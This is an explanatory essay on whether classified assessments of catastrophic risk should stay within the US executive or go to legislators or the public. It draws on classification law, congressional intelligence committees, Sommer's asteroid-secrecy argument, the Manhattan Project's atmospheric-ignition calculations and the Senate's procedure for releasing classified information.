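# Who should see classified assessments of catastrophic risk: the executive, legislators or the public

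## What these assessments are and who may read them

A catastrophic-risk assessment is an official judgement of how likely a mass-casualty or society-wide disaster is and what it would do. Governments write these assessments about nuclear war, reactor accidents, pandemics and the collapse of ecosystems. The White House added a newer subject in 2026, when *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered federal agencies to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models. Many assessments are secret, and an official who holds one must decide whether to share it only with colleagues in the executive branch, with some or all legislators, or with everyone.

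Suppose a US intelligence agency concludes that an accident at a foreign laboratory could start a pandemic. Part of its evidence comes from a technician at the laboratory who secretly reports on broken safety equipment. Health officials would want to start work on a vaccine, legislators would have to fund it, and the public would have to live through any outbreak. But if the full assessment becomes public, the technician may be killed.

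### What such a paper contains

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) is public and has all the usual parts: a scenario, likelihoods and confidence ratings. The scenario is a reasonable worst case, the British planning term for the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding extreme and very unlikely versions. In this scenario, species keep disappearing until forests, reefs and mangroves pass a point of no return. The analysts express likelihood in standard phrases that stand for ranges of probability. They see a "realistic possibility", roughly 40% to just under 50%, that the boreal forests of Russia and Canada start to collapse from 2030. They have low confidence in that judgement, a rating based on how good the evidence is and how easily new evidence could change the judgement.

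Britain imports 40% of its food, and the analysts think it unlikely that the country could feed itself if ecosystem collapse led other states to compete for supplies. They drew on published science and a series of workshops with 81 experts. They say that they lack data on the Congo basin, and that the true thresholds for collapse may be higher or lower than the ones scientists have found.

Almost nothing in that paper depends on a spy, but the laboratory paper does, and particular parts of its text are the reason to keep it secret. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows American officials to classify information only if it falls into one of eight categories and they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The categories include intelligence sources and methods, material that foreign governments supplied in confidence, weak points in infrastructure,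 and weapons of mass destruction.

A bare estimate that a pandemic has, say, a one in twenty chance of occurring is hard to place under any of these headings, although "foreign relations" can be read broadly. Information about the technician fits easily, as does a passage on which parts of the country's emergency system would fail first. The stated gaps can also be sensitive, since they would show the foreign government what the agency does not know. Officials may also classify a compilation of public facts if the combination reveals something new. That rule matters for disaster papers because they tend to gather a country's weak points in one place.

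### Classification, clearance and need to know

Law or rule restricts classified information to people with clearance because officials judge that its disclosure would harm national security. The American system has three levels. Officials mark a paper Confidential if they expect its disclosure to cause damage to national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". If they have significant doubt that information needs to be secret, they are supposed to leave it unclassified. The Atomic Energy Act sets separate rules for nuclear weapons information.

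To read a classified paper under the order, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that they are eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. The order defines need to know as a determination within the executive branch that the reader requires this particular information to perform or assist in "a lawful and authorized governmental function". This puts the official with the laboratory paper in an odd position, because the executive branch judges whether legislators' work requires the paper and might also prefer to keep them from seeing it.

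Ordinary citizens have no governmental function, so they can never meet the test, however much the danger concerns them. They have to wait until someone declassifies the paper. The order allows narrow exceptions. Agencies may waive the need to know, but not the clearance, for historical researchers and certain former senior officials. If there is an imminent threat to life, an agency head may also disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible, but must keep both the number of people and the amount of information to a minimum. The head of a hospital system might learn about the laboratory this way, though the information would stay classified.

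Members of Congress need no clearance to see classified information because of the constitutional office they hold, according to *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, a guide from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. Cabinet secretaries and the director of the CIA, who are appointed, do need one, according to the trade site ClearanceJobs.

### One paper's path through Washington

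The laboratory paper might become a national intelligence estimate, the US intelligence agencies' joint written judgement on a question, including any dissents. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates*, written in 2011 by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes how an estimate is produced. The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts, circulates terms of reference that divide up the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, senior officials from all the agencies argue over it, and the agency heads and the Director of National Intelligence consider the result. The finished estimate goes to the president, senior policymakers and the intelligence committees of the House and the Senate.

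The president can see everything behind it, including the technician's identity, but Congress usually cannot. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress as a Consumer of Intelligence Information*, also from 2011, lists what the executive does not routinely share with Congress: the identities of sources, the methods of collection, raw intelligence, and papers tailored to top officials, such as the President's Daily Brief. Legislators get "finished" intelligence, which analysts have already interpreted. The committees did obtain the names of some sources while investigating CIA operations in Nicaragua in the 1980s. But in 2002 President George W. Bush refused to let the congressional inquiry into the September 11 attacks read the daily brief of 6 August 2001, which contained an article headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in U.S."

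The law on congressional access is unsettled. By statute, the president must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and the executive may not refuse them information on the ground that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure. But the executive has maintained that it need not share all national intelligence, while the committees have claimed unrestricted access in principle. As of 2011, no court had resolved the dispute.

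The Gang of Eight, a smaller audience than the full intelligence committees, consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the chairs and ranking minority members of the two committees. Its legal basis is narrower than news coverage suggests, which often makes the group sound like the normal place for grave secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) explains that the statute lets the president limit notice to the eight only for covert action, meaning operations abroad in which the American role is to stay hidden. After 180 days, he must either notify every member of the intelligence committees or explain why not.

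Briefing only the Gang of Eight, or only the four committee leaders, on other sensitive intelligence rests on custom. No statute requires the laboratory paper to go to the eight first, but if an official briefs only them, the 180-day period does not begin.

Whether members outside a committee can see a classified assessment it holds depends on the committee's own rules, which the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) describes. In the House, the intelligence committee's chair decides on requests after consulting the ranking member. An outside member may get the whole assessment, part of it, a briefing or nothing, and the committee also decides whether she may take notes or bring cleared staff. The executive can ask for tighter limits. The House Armed Services Committee's written rules are more open, giving access to any representative with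 the right clearance and a need to know. Representatives, unlike senators, must swear an oath of secrecy before they see anything classified.

A member who gets permission will normally read the paper in a secure reading room, which is guarded and from which no copies may be taken. In the United States, such a room is called a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), and the House manual allows Top Secret papers to be stored only there. Who can read a paper has long depended on where it can be stored. According to a CIA history, the committees had no place to keep intelligence reports in the agency's early years, so it could not leave any with them.

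She may also have to read it without help from her own office. According to the Congressional Research Service, each representative may have at most two cleared staff, and neither may hold the extra clearance for "sensitive compartmented information", which covers intelligence sources and methods. Senators also get two, with a third for those on certain committees. POGO argues that such gaps weaken Congress, because members depend on staff to sift the material and brief them. Few legislators, for example, could judge the virology in a paper on laboratory safety without help.

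The public is the last to see the paper. An official with the authority may declassify it once it no longer needs protection, or in exceptional cases sooner, if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. Otherwise, under the Obama administration's order, records of historical value are declassified after 25 years by default, with exemptions. The paper stays classified even if a newspaper prints it, so officials who know the facts may still be unable to confirm or correct the story.

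In Britain, ministers sit in Parliament, so some legislators read even papers that never leave the executive, but an ordinary member of Parliament has no right to see classified papers. The nearest equivalent to the American committees is the Intelligence and Security Committee, a small cross-party group. The prime minister nominates its members and sees its reports before publication.

### Accuracy, leaks and alarm

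Any choice of audience can be judged by what it does to accuracy, to the risk of a leak and to public alarm.

Accuracy applies both to the paper and to what its readers come to believe, and one can be accurate when the other is not. According to the Congressional Research Service, significant parts of the 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction were wrong. A legislator who read its main judgements carefully would have believed that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. In late 1990, the problem was partly that readers lacked other information. Intelligence assessments predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties, and several senators on the intelligence committee voted against the war largely for that reason. The ground war ended in days. A former committee staffer later said that the committee had never received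 information on American forces, including the plan to use stealth aircraft.

Readers can also come away from a sound paper with a false belief. Someone who skims the British ecosystem assessment might remember that the forests will collapse in 2030 but forget the probability, the low confidence and that the scenario is a worst case. Even a careful reader could be confused, because the UK government attaches low confidence to its summary judgement on early collapse, which names South East Asia's coral reefs, but medium confidence to the same reefs in its list of regions.

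A leak is the unauthorized disclosure of secret information. If the president decides to publish the laboratory paper, that is a release, even if many officials object. The chance of a leak and the harm it would do need separate estimates because they depend on different things. Executive officials argue that each additional person briefed raises the chance of a leak, whether deliberate or careless. The harm depends mostly on which part is disclosed. If the press publishes only the likelihood, the foreign government is embarrassed and may become less cooperative. If the press publishes the technician's reports, the agency loses its source of information about the laboratory, and the technician may be arrested or killed.

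Alarm is increased fear or concern, and it may lead to sensible action. Panic is behaviour, such as flight, hoarding or a bank run, that harms the people who do it or those around them. Officials who worry about "causing panic" often confuse the two. If news of the laboratory led people to demand vaccine research and keep some masks at home, that would be alarm, and arguably the point of telling them. It would be panic if they emptied the pharmacies of drugs that sick people needed that week.

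The Obama administration's order on classification lists eight grounds for classifying information, and public alarm is not among them. The order defines damage to national security as harm to national defence or foreign relations, and it forbids officials to classify information to hide administrative error or prevent embarrassment. An official who wants to keep a paper secret because it would frighten people therefore has to justify the secrecy on one of the listed grounds. A feared bank run might just fit under "economic matters relating to the national security", but ordinary worry would not.

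### The cases that stay hidden

The evidence on all three outcomes comes from historical cases, which are a biased sample. Outsiders learn about a secret assessment when someone declassifies it, leaks it, or investigates what went wrong. Secrets that officials kept without harm are under-counted, so the known cases probably make secrecy look more damaging, and leaks more common, than they are.

Because of the classification rules, papers on nuclear and biological catastrophe are among the most likely to be missing from the public record. Agencies may exempt records from release at 25 years if the contents would help someone build weapons of mass destruction or would reveal current weaknesses in infrastructure. Most exempted records should open at 50 years, but key design concepts for such weapons can stay closed longer. If a record's existence is classified, an agency may refuse to confirm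 or deny that it has the record.

The error can also run the other way, because some harm from secrecy is invisible too. If a town was never warned of a danger and nobody later found the assessment, its losses look like bad luck. The documented cases can show that a given kind of failure happens and how it came about, but not how often it happens, because nobody outside government knows how many assessments there were.

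## The case for keeping assessments inside the executive

The official with the laboratory paper has good reasons to keep it inside the executive branch. An enemy could exploit the weak points it lists, and the foreign government could use it to find the technician. The analysts may write more honestly if they expect few readers. And the executive may need a few weeks to act before anyone else reacts to the news.

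### Information hazards

The first of these worries is about what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an information hazard. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines this as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. A mistaken assessment can also do damage, but it falls outside the definition, so this argument for secrecy is strongest for assessments that are correct.

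Bostrom names more than thirty kinds of hazard, and most, such as spoiling the ending of a film, have little to do with state secrets. Data hazards are relevant because they come from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and hardly anyone would want such details published. An idea hazard needs no details, because a capable reader can work them out from the general idea, or just from learning that the thing is possible.

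Attention hazards are the kind of information hazard that best fits disaster assessments. An attacker has many possible ways to do harm and must search for an effective one, so an official paper that ranks a country's weaknesses can shorten the search considerably, even if every fact in it is already public. Bostrom points out that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions are to an adversary. The same reasoning could support keeping the US benchmark for AI models' cyber capabilities secret. It is much weaker for the British ecosystem assessment, because an enemy could not easily use a paper on boreal forests to make them collapse.

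The danger to the technician is what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, in which an opponent becomes stronger by learning something. Concerns about exposing sources and methods fall into this category, even when the risk being assessed is natural.

Bostrom does not say how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing. He also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire, because an adversary who notices the effort to hide an idea may conclude it is valuable. He adds that policies restricting information have often served special interests. An official can use his categories to decide which pages of a paper are dangerous, but not who should read the rest.

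### Frank advice and time to act

Analysts may also soften their advice when they expect a large audience. Bostrom cites a study of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates. The researchers found evidence that members voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts of its meetings, and the quality of debate seemed to fall. An analyst who thinks the government's vaccine plan is hopeless might likewise tone down that judgment if she expects to see it in a newspaper.

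This is some evidence against publishing assessments, but only weak evidence against sharing them with legislators in confidence, which the study did not examine. It also applies more to drafts and arguments than to findings, so an agency could protect the record of who argued for what and still share its conclusion. In any case, sparing officials embarrassment is not a lawful ground for secrecy.

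A government that learns of a danger first can also act first. Health officials can buy a large stock of an antiviral drug faster and more cheaply before other buyers hear why they want it, though other countries may then go without. Diplomats can press a foreign government to repair a laboratory's safety equipment while it can still do so without public embarrassment. Engineers can strengthen a weak part of the power grid before an attacker learns of it. These are good reasons for delaying disclosure, but they no longer apply once the drug has been delivered or the grid repaired.

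### Sommer's argument about asteroids

At a scientific meeting in Denver in February 2003, Geoffrey Sommer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advises the US government, made an extreme case for not telling the public about an asteroid on course to hit the Earth. "If an extinction-type impact is inevitable," he said, "then ignorance for the populace is bliss." *Preparing for The Big One* (Amos, 2003) reports his reasoning that if nobody can intercept the asteroid or move people out of its way, a warning saves no lives, but the panic and overreaction it causes do harm.

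He expected policymakers to overreact too, according to The Independent's *Armageddon asteroids 'best kept secret'*. By his reasoning, most of the executive should not be told either.

The argument is that officials should issue a warning if p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability of the impact, L is the loss that people could prevent if they were warned, and C is the harm the warning would do to society. In Sommer's case L is zero, so officials should stay silent if a warning would do any harm, even if the impact is certain.

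But L is zero only if officials are certain that nothing can be done. Clark Chapman, an asteroid scientist, told the same meeting that a spacecraft could push an asteroid off course given enough time. He was more worried about comets, which astronomers may not see until a few months or a year before they arrive. A large comet therefore fits Sommer's case better than an asteroid does, but even then some people might survive in mines or stocked shelters.

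Suppose officials think there is a one in a thousand chance that a warning would save one person in 10,000. With eight billion people alive, one in 10,000 is 800,000 people, so the warning would save 800 lives in expectation. Panic might kill more than that. But the 800,000 survivors might also prevent human extinction, and anyone who gives extinction extra weight would find it hard to justify withholding the warning.

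Secrecy also makes it harder to discover that L is not zero, because most of the engineers who might find a way to deflect the object or survive the impact would not know about the threat. NASA once refused to give copies of a planetary defence report to anyone outside the study team, according to Secrecy News' *NASA Tries, Fails to Withhold Planetary Defense Report*. The report leaked to the B612 Foundation, a private group that was working on the problem and hoped to alter an asteroid's orbit by 2015.

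Sommer's calculation also leaves out what people would choose to do with the time they had left. Some would travel to see a parent or a child, and others would pray or stop going to work. "I'd certainly want to know," said Lee Clarke, a sociologist who studies disasters and spoke at the same meeting.

Bostrom discusses a similar case, in which a dying mother might receive a letter telling her that her son has been killed in a war. If the letter comes too late, she dies in peace. But she might want to change her will if she knew, and on some moral theories her life goes worse if she is ignorant of the thing she cares about most.

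A defender of Sommer could reply that many people would rather not know, and that they can't avoid the news once it is out. That is true, so either policy overrides somebody's wishes. But silence is also unfair, because the officials who know can go home to their families while everyone else is at work.

A policy of silence would also do harm when no asteroid is coming. NASA's survey had found about 650 asteroids wider than a kilometre by 2003, none of which threatened the Earth. If people know that officials would hide a hopeless case, that finding reassures them less.

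The reaction to Sommer's remarks gives some support to this worry. A commentary accompanying TerraDaily's *The Human Dimesions Of A Near-Earth Object Impact* (2003) complained that asteroid researchers faced a credibility crisis and said that conspiracy theorists were delighted. *The Time Is Now* (Dye, 2003) reported that Sommer stopped giving interviews on the subject because his remarks had angered so many people.

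Sommer was more moderate in his dissertation at RAND's graduate school, which examined a policy of reassuring the public by demonstrating that an asteroid can be deflected (Sommer 2004). He complained that analysts often treat uncertain costs as if they did not exist. That is a fair criticism of anyone who sets C at zero, although C may be lower than he feared, since people reacted calmly to a published asteroid warning in 2025. In his Denver remarks, he made a similar mistake about uncertain benefits. He also argued that people who issue warnings should not stand to benefit from them, and the same reasoning applies to people who withhold them.

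Asteroid specialists have since built their system around disclosure. An international warning network, IAWN, collects and processes observations, and the report of its workshop on communication calls on scientists to explain the hazard so that public policy can match the risk. David's *Asteroid Impact Threat* quotes a specialist, Galache, who sees no point in discovering a danger if nobody can warn the people affected. Galache was thinking of impacts that people could prepare for. He and Sommer may largely agree, since both judge a warning by what people can do with it.

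### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, a small group inside the executive had to assess a danger to everyone alive. In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer gathered theoretical physicists at Berkeley to study how a bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to set off others, the reaction could spread through the atmosphere.

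Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, dismissed the idea almost immediately, but Oppenheimer still took it to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's work in Chicago. Bethe recalled in a 1991 interview, quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, that Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, whose work "put the question really at rest".

Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943 on whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The report available today, LA-602, is by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. It dates from August 1946, more than a year after the first bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, though popular accounts sometimes place it before the test. LA-602 is therefore only indirect evidence of what the physicists had worked out when they went ahead with Trinity.

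The physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to hot air with the rate at which electrons in the air radiate energy away. The radiation escapes because air is largely transparent to it. If the losses are larger than the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Where the physicists were unsure of a quantity, they chose the value that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they collided.

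Even so, the calculated losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was smallest at extremely high temperatures, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains, but no planned bomb could heat enough air to those temperatures. The physicists estimated that the heated region would need a radius of about 57 metres. To heat that much air, a fission bomb would have had to consume more than a thousand tonnes of nuclear explosive with perfect efficiency, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

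Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's main conclusion, that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started". The report's last page is more cautious, calling further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere catastrophically.

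Many accounts also give odds of three in a million, a figure from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959. He told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science also quotes him as saying that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

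No known calculation from the project produces a probability like Compton's. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy lost to energy gained. To turn that into odds, someone would have had to estimate how likely the physicists were to have made an error or overlooked a reaction. Teller came closest in an October 1945 letter to Enrico Fermi, where he wrote, without giving a number, that the risks had been greater at the first test because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

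People on the Manhattan Project knew enough about the possibility that the bomb would destroy the world to joke about it. At Trinity, Fermi offered bets on whether it would destroy the whole world or just New Mexico. James Conant, one of the project's senior scientific administrators, heard such jokes minutes before the test, and when he saw the flash he briefly thought it had happened. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, wrote in *The Doomsday Machine* that there is no evidence that the scientists ever told civilian authorities about the risk. They may have done so without leaving a record, but nobody has shown that Roosevelt or Truman knew.

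### The congressional leaders of 1944

Congress had been paying for the Manhattan Project without knowing it, because the War Department took the money from broad military appropriations. By early 1944 the sums were becoming too large to hide without help from congressional leaders. On 18 February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall and Vannevar Bush, the government's chief scientific organiser, met three leaders of the House: Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin. In June, Stimson and Bush met four senators for a similar discussion. The two meetings included seven of the 531 members of Congress.

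Leslie Groves, the general who ran the project, described the meetings in his memoirs. The officials explained that the aim was to build an enormously powerful bomb and that Germany might build one first, and they discussed the cost and progress of the work. The leaders agreed to help get the funding approved without a public explanation, so most members voted for it without knowing what it was for.

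The usual accounts of these meetings do not mention atmospheric ignition. The officials had come to secure money, and the leaders were in a poor position to ask about dangers that nobody had raised. They could not consult their staff or a physicist of their own choosing without breaking the secrecy they had just accepted. They could judge whether a bomb that worked as described was worth the money, but not whether it was safe to test.

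The briefings protected the programme, which got its money without a public debate in Congress. Defenders of executive secrecy can fairly add that telling the seven legislators about the risk of igniting nitrogen in the atmosphere would not have improved the calculation of that risk.

### Who checks the people in charge

The main objection to keeping assessments inside the executive is that the people who run a programme judge its dangers alone. They have spent years on it, and their reputations depend on it. Richard Feynman, who worked on the atomic bomb, thought he had been right to join while Hitler might get one first. Germany surrendered two months before the first bomb was tested, and Bostrom reports that Feynman later believed he had failed morally by not reconsidering once it was clear that Germany would not get one first.

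In early 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman raised a similar concern, that a planned underwater test might set off fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he told Bethe that, to an outsider, the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". He also feared a public backlash against science if people later learned that the evidence for safety had been flimsy. His letter reached Groves, but it is unclear whether it changed anything.

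Defenders of secrecy reply that internal reviewers can check the assessments, and the ignition case partly supports them. Bethe challenged Teller's idea at once, and Konopinski and his colleagues made assumptions unfavorable to the answer their employers wanted. They also seem to have been right. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, published a more thorough analysis and concluded that no bomb could set off a spreading nuclear reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

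However, Konopinski and Teller belonged to the programme they were reviewing, and Teller was the leading advocate of the much larger hydrogen bomb. An outsider also appears to have partly prompted the 1979 study: H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist who had revived the question in a magazine article four years earlier. Many physicists scorned his article, but he had asked for new calculations on a modern computer.

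An executive that wants to rely on internal review could improve on the Manhattan Project's approach by choosing reviewers from outside the programme, giving them all the data and letting them report directly to the president. Such reviewers could check the physics at least as well as a legislator or a newspaper, but they would have no special authority to decide how large a chance of destroying the atmosphere was acceptable. By his own account, Compton chose three in a million, and the people who would have died if he was wrong had no say.

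## The case for telling legislators in confidence

A few well-informed legislators could have asked Compton to justify accepting odds of three in a million. Voters had elected them, and Congress controlled the project's money. They could also have read the whole calculation without Germany learning anything about the bomb.

The same reasoning applies to the laboratory paper. Congress would have to fund the vaccine, and health officials may need new legal powers to quarantine travellers. Legislators who vote on these measures should know how likely an accident is and how good the evidence is, but they rarely need the technician's name. An official who disagrees with the president can do little except write a memo or resign, but legislators who think he is doing too little can summon his officials, hold up his appointments or refuse to fund something else he wants.

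### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress came closest to this ideal with the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw American nuclear weapons and reactors from 1946 to 1977. By law, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over from the Manhattan Project, had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The Congressional Research Service's 2004 report *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how extensively members used that right.

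The committee had advantages that the seven legislators who heard about the bomb in 1944 lacked. It had nine members from each chamber, with no more than five of the nine from one party. It could hire its own experts and use the commission's staff and facilities. It employed about 20 people, while Congress limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to inform the committee to the Defense Department's nuclear work and required every other agency to supply any information on atomic energy that the committee requested.

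Members insisted on seeing information while a decision was still open. From 1951, the commission had to submit any proposal to share secret nuclear data with another country to the committee and wait 30 days, which gave Congress time to block it. Lewis Strauss, who became the commission's chair in 1953, kept some information from the committee because he was also a confidential adviser to President Eisenhower. Members fought him over it, and in 1958 he declined another term. They agreed to confirm his successor only after the nominee assured them that he shared their view of how to run the agency.

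This access was valuable. Senator Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many nuclear weapons the military had or where they were. He found out after he joined the joint committee in 1971.

One scholar credited the committee with the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, with saving the first nuclear submarine from hostile admirals, and with almost every advance in civilian nuclear power. The first claim gives the committee too much credit, since President Truman made that decision, although the committee's chairman pressed him hard. All of these were successes in building more nuclear technology, and none involved the committee finding a danger that the executive had missed.

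Nearly all the members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy believed in nuclear power. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal, who published a study of the committee in 1961, thought its essential feature was a "positive sense of mission". In the early years, members generally defended the Atomic Energy Commission against criticism from elsewhere in Congress. By the 1970s campaigners were worried about reactor safety, and in 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Congress abolished the committee the next year.

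Secrecy probably made the problem worse. Other members of Congress could not see the committee's information, so they mostly followed its advice. The committee settled many important questions in negotiations with the executive, and each chamber then received a single bill with few alternatives. Committee members had no term limit, and few left. After a decade or two, they were in much the same position as the Manhattan Project's internal reviewers, because they had helped build the programme whose dangers they were supposed to judge.

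Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy promoted nuclear power while overseeing it. This is a good reason to choose overseers with different interests and to replace them regularly. It is a weaker reason to exclude legislators, because officials at the Atomic Energy Commission were promoters too. When members of Congress began to doubt the safety of nuclear power, they used their authority to break up both the commission and the committee.

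Since the 1970s, the House and Senate intelligence committees have had the same right to information that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had, but the executive has not deferred to them in the same way. The Congressional Research Service questioned whether they were using the right properly or whether it had lost some of its force. The joint committee also had tools that they lack. It handled almost all nuclear legislation, and it could use a legislative veto, a procedure for blocking executive decisions that the Supreme Court struck down in 1983.

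### How many legislators to tell

An official who decides to inform Congress can brief the Gang of Eight, a full committee or every member of a chamber.

| | Gang of Eight | Full intelligence committee | All members of a chamber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may attend | The eight party and committee leaders | Every member of the committee | All 100 senators or all 435 representatives |
| Notes | Not allowed, according to critics | Generally allowed, but classified notes stay in secure storage | Varies with the briefing |
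| Cleared staff | Generally excluded | Committee staff can help | Varies with the briefing |
| Outside experts | No regular way to consult them | Cleared experts can testify in a closed hearing | No regular way to consult them |
| What members can do | Object to the president, or press for a change in funding | Hold closed hearings, write legislation, begin a formal release | Vote on money and laws, and discuss the matter with others who attended |

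In 1980 Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure, which lets a president inform only eight legislators. Earlier that year, President Carter had sent a secret mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees in advance, because he feared a leak. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller number of members, so that at least someone in Congress would know. Telling eight legislators is a clear improvement if the president would otherwise tell nobody.

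But critics quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* complain that the eight cannot take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with other members of their committees. These limits would seriously handicap anyone reading the laboratory paper. A party leader might hear once, from the officials responsible for the response, that a leak is unlikely. She could not ask a virologist about it, and she would have no notes to check if the officials gave her a different estimate six months later.

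Defenders of the procedure reply that the eight are powerful people who can take an objection straight to the president. They can also influence funding. The CIA often starts a covert action with money from a reserve fund that Congress tops up each year, and the eight could urge the committees to withhold the next top-up, though they would generally have to explain why. The procedure's sponsors in 1980 expected the eight to decide when to tell the committees, but the committees seem never to have written rules for this. According to people in Congress who took part, whatever practices exist came about because the executive insisted on them.

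A full committee can better challenge an assessment because its staff can compare it with last year's, and its members can question a scientist with a security clearance who disagrees with the official presenting it. The Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration*, a guide to Congress and the intelligence agencies, treats briefing the full committee as the norm even for covert action.

The democratic case is strongest for telling all members of Congress, because they all vote on the budget. In October 2001, after allegations that legislators had leaked classified information, President George W. Bush tried to limit classified briefings to the eight senior members known as the Gang of Eight. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Informing Congress*, members of both chambers objected almost unanimously, and the administration suspended the order after five days.

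Large briefings leave little time for each member's questions, though, and busy members often ignore what they are offered, as when few read the 2002 estimate on Iraq. A chamber that wants a debate can hold a secret session, which the Constitution permits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Secret Sessions of the House and Senate*. Members could then argue with one another about the laboratory, whereas in a briefing they mostly listen to officials.

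A full committee seems the best first audience for most catastrophic-risk assessments, because it is the smallest group with the staff and time to test what officials tell it. If the government later needs a large sum of money or a new law, the committee can help prepare a briefing for all the legislators who have to vote.

### From secret knowledge to public debate

If the committee decides that the public should hear about the laboratory and the president disagrees, the quickest protection for a member who wants to speak is the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause. It bars anyone outside Congress from holding legislators to account for what they say in either chamber. A senator could read the assessment aloud on the Senate floor, and no prosecutor could charge her for it.

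In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into the record. The Supreme Court ruled the following year that the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protected what he did at the meeting, but not his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers. A senator who gives the same information to a reporter cannot count on the clause either.

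The Senate's ethics committee may still investigate the senator for an unauthorised disclosure of intelligence, and the Senate can censure or expel her. She would also be making the decision alone, and might not know which harmless-looking detail would lead the foreign government to the technician.

Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400, the 1976 measure that set up the Senate Intelligence Committee, lets the Senate decide collectively whether to release classified information. Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) explains the first steps. The committee must vote that disclosure would serve the public interest. If the executive supplied the information and wants it kept secret, the committee must consult the Senate's majority and minority leaders and then notify the president.

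The president has five days to object. He must object personally and in writing, give his reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest is grave enough to outweigh any public interest in disclosure. The committee may publish if he doesn't object. If he does, the committee or the two leaders acting together can refer the question to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes in public. The Senate can release all or part of the information over his objection, so it could publish the likelihood of an accident and withhold the technician's reports.

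The full Senate had apparently never taken such a vote by 2014, according to Point of Order, and no later vote seems to be on record. Reports differ on whether anyone had used the earlier steps. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that nobody had ever used the provision, while Common Dreams (2014) counted one use, for a document on the Bush administration's legal arguments for torture. Even if that count is right, the full Senate may not have voted, because the committee can publish on its own if the president does not object.

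The power's effect is hard to judge when nobody uses it. In 2014 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall said they were willing to invoke section 8 if the White House kept delaying a report on the CIA's use of torture. The committee published a declassified summary that December, but it might have done so anyway. Members who worried about the government's mass collection of telephone records said that secrecy prevented them from warning the public, but they never tried to use section 8.

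The House has a similar rule, and its intelligence committee used it in early 2018 to release a memo criticising the FBI. President Trump wanted the memo published, so that case is weak evidence of what happens when a president resists.

A member can also ask a government advisory board to review whether a document is properly classified, but this is a weak route because the board can only recommend a change. The Federation of American Scientists' *Senator's Challenge to War Powers Secrecy Blocked* found that none of the board's recommendations had ever overturned a classification.

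Section 8 would work reasonably well for a slow danger such as an unsafe laboratory, but it is less useful once an outbreak has started. If the president objects, the process could easily take two weeks, and an epidemic can double in size several times before the Senate votes.

### The senators' briefing of 24 January 2020

A common objection to confidential briefings is that a privileged few can protect themselves while the public gets no warning. The best-known test of this objection is the early weeks of the coronavirus pandemic.

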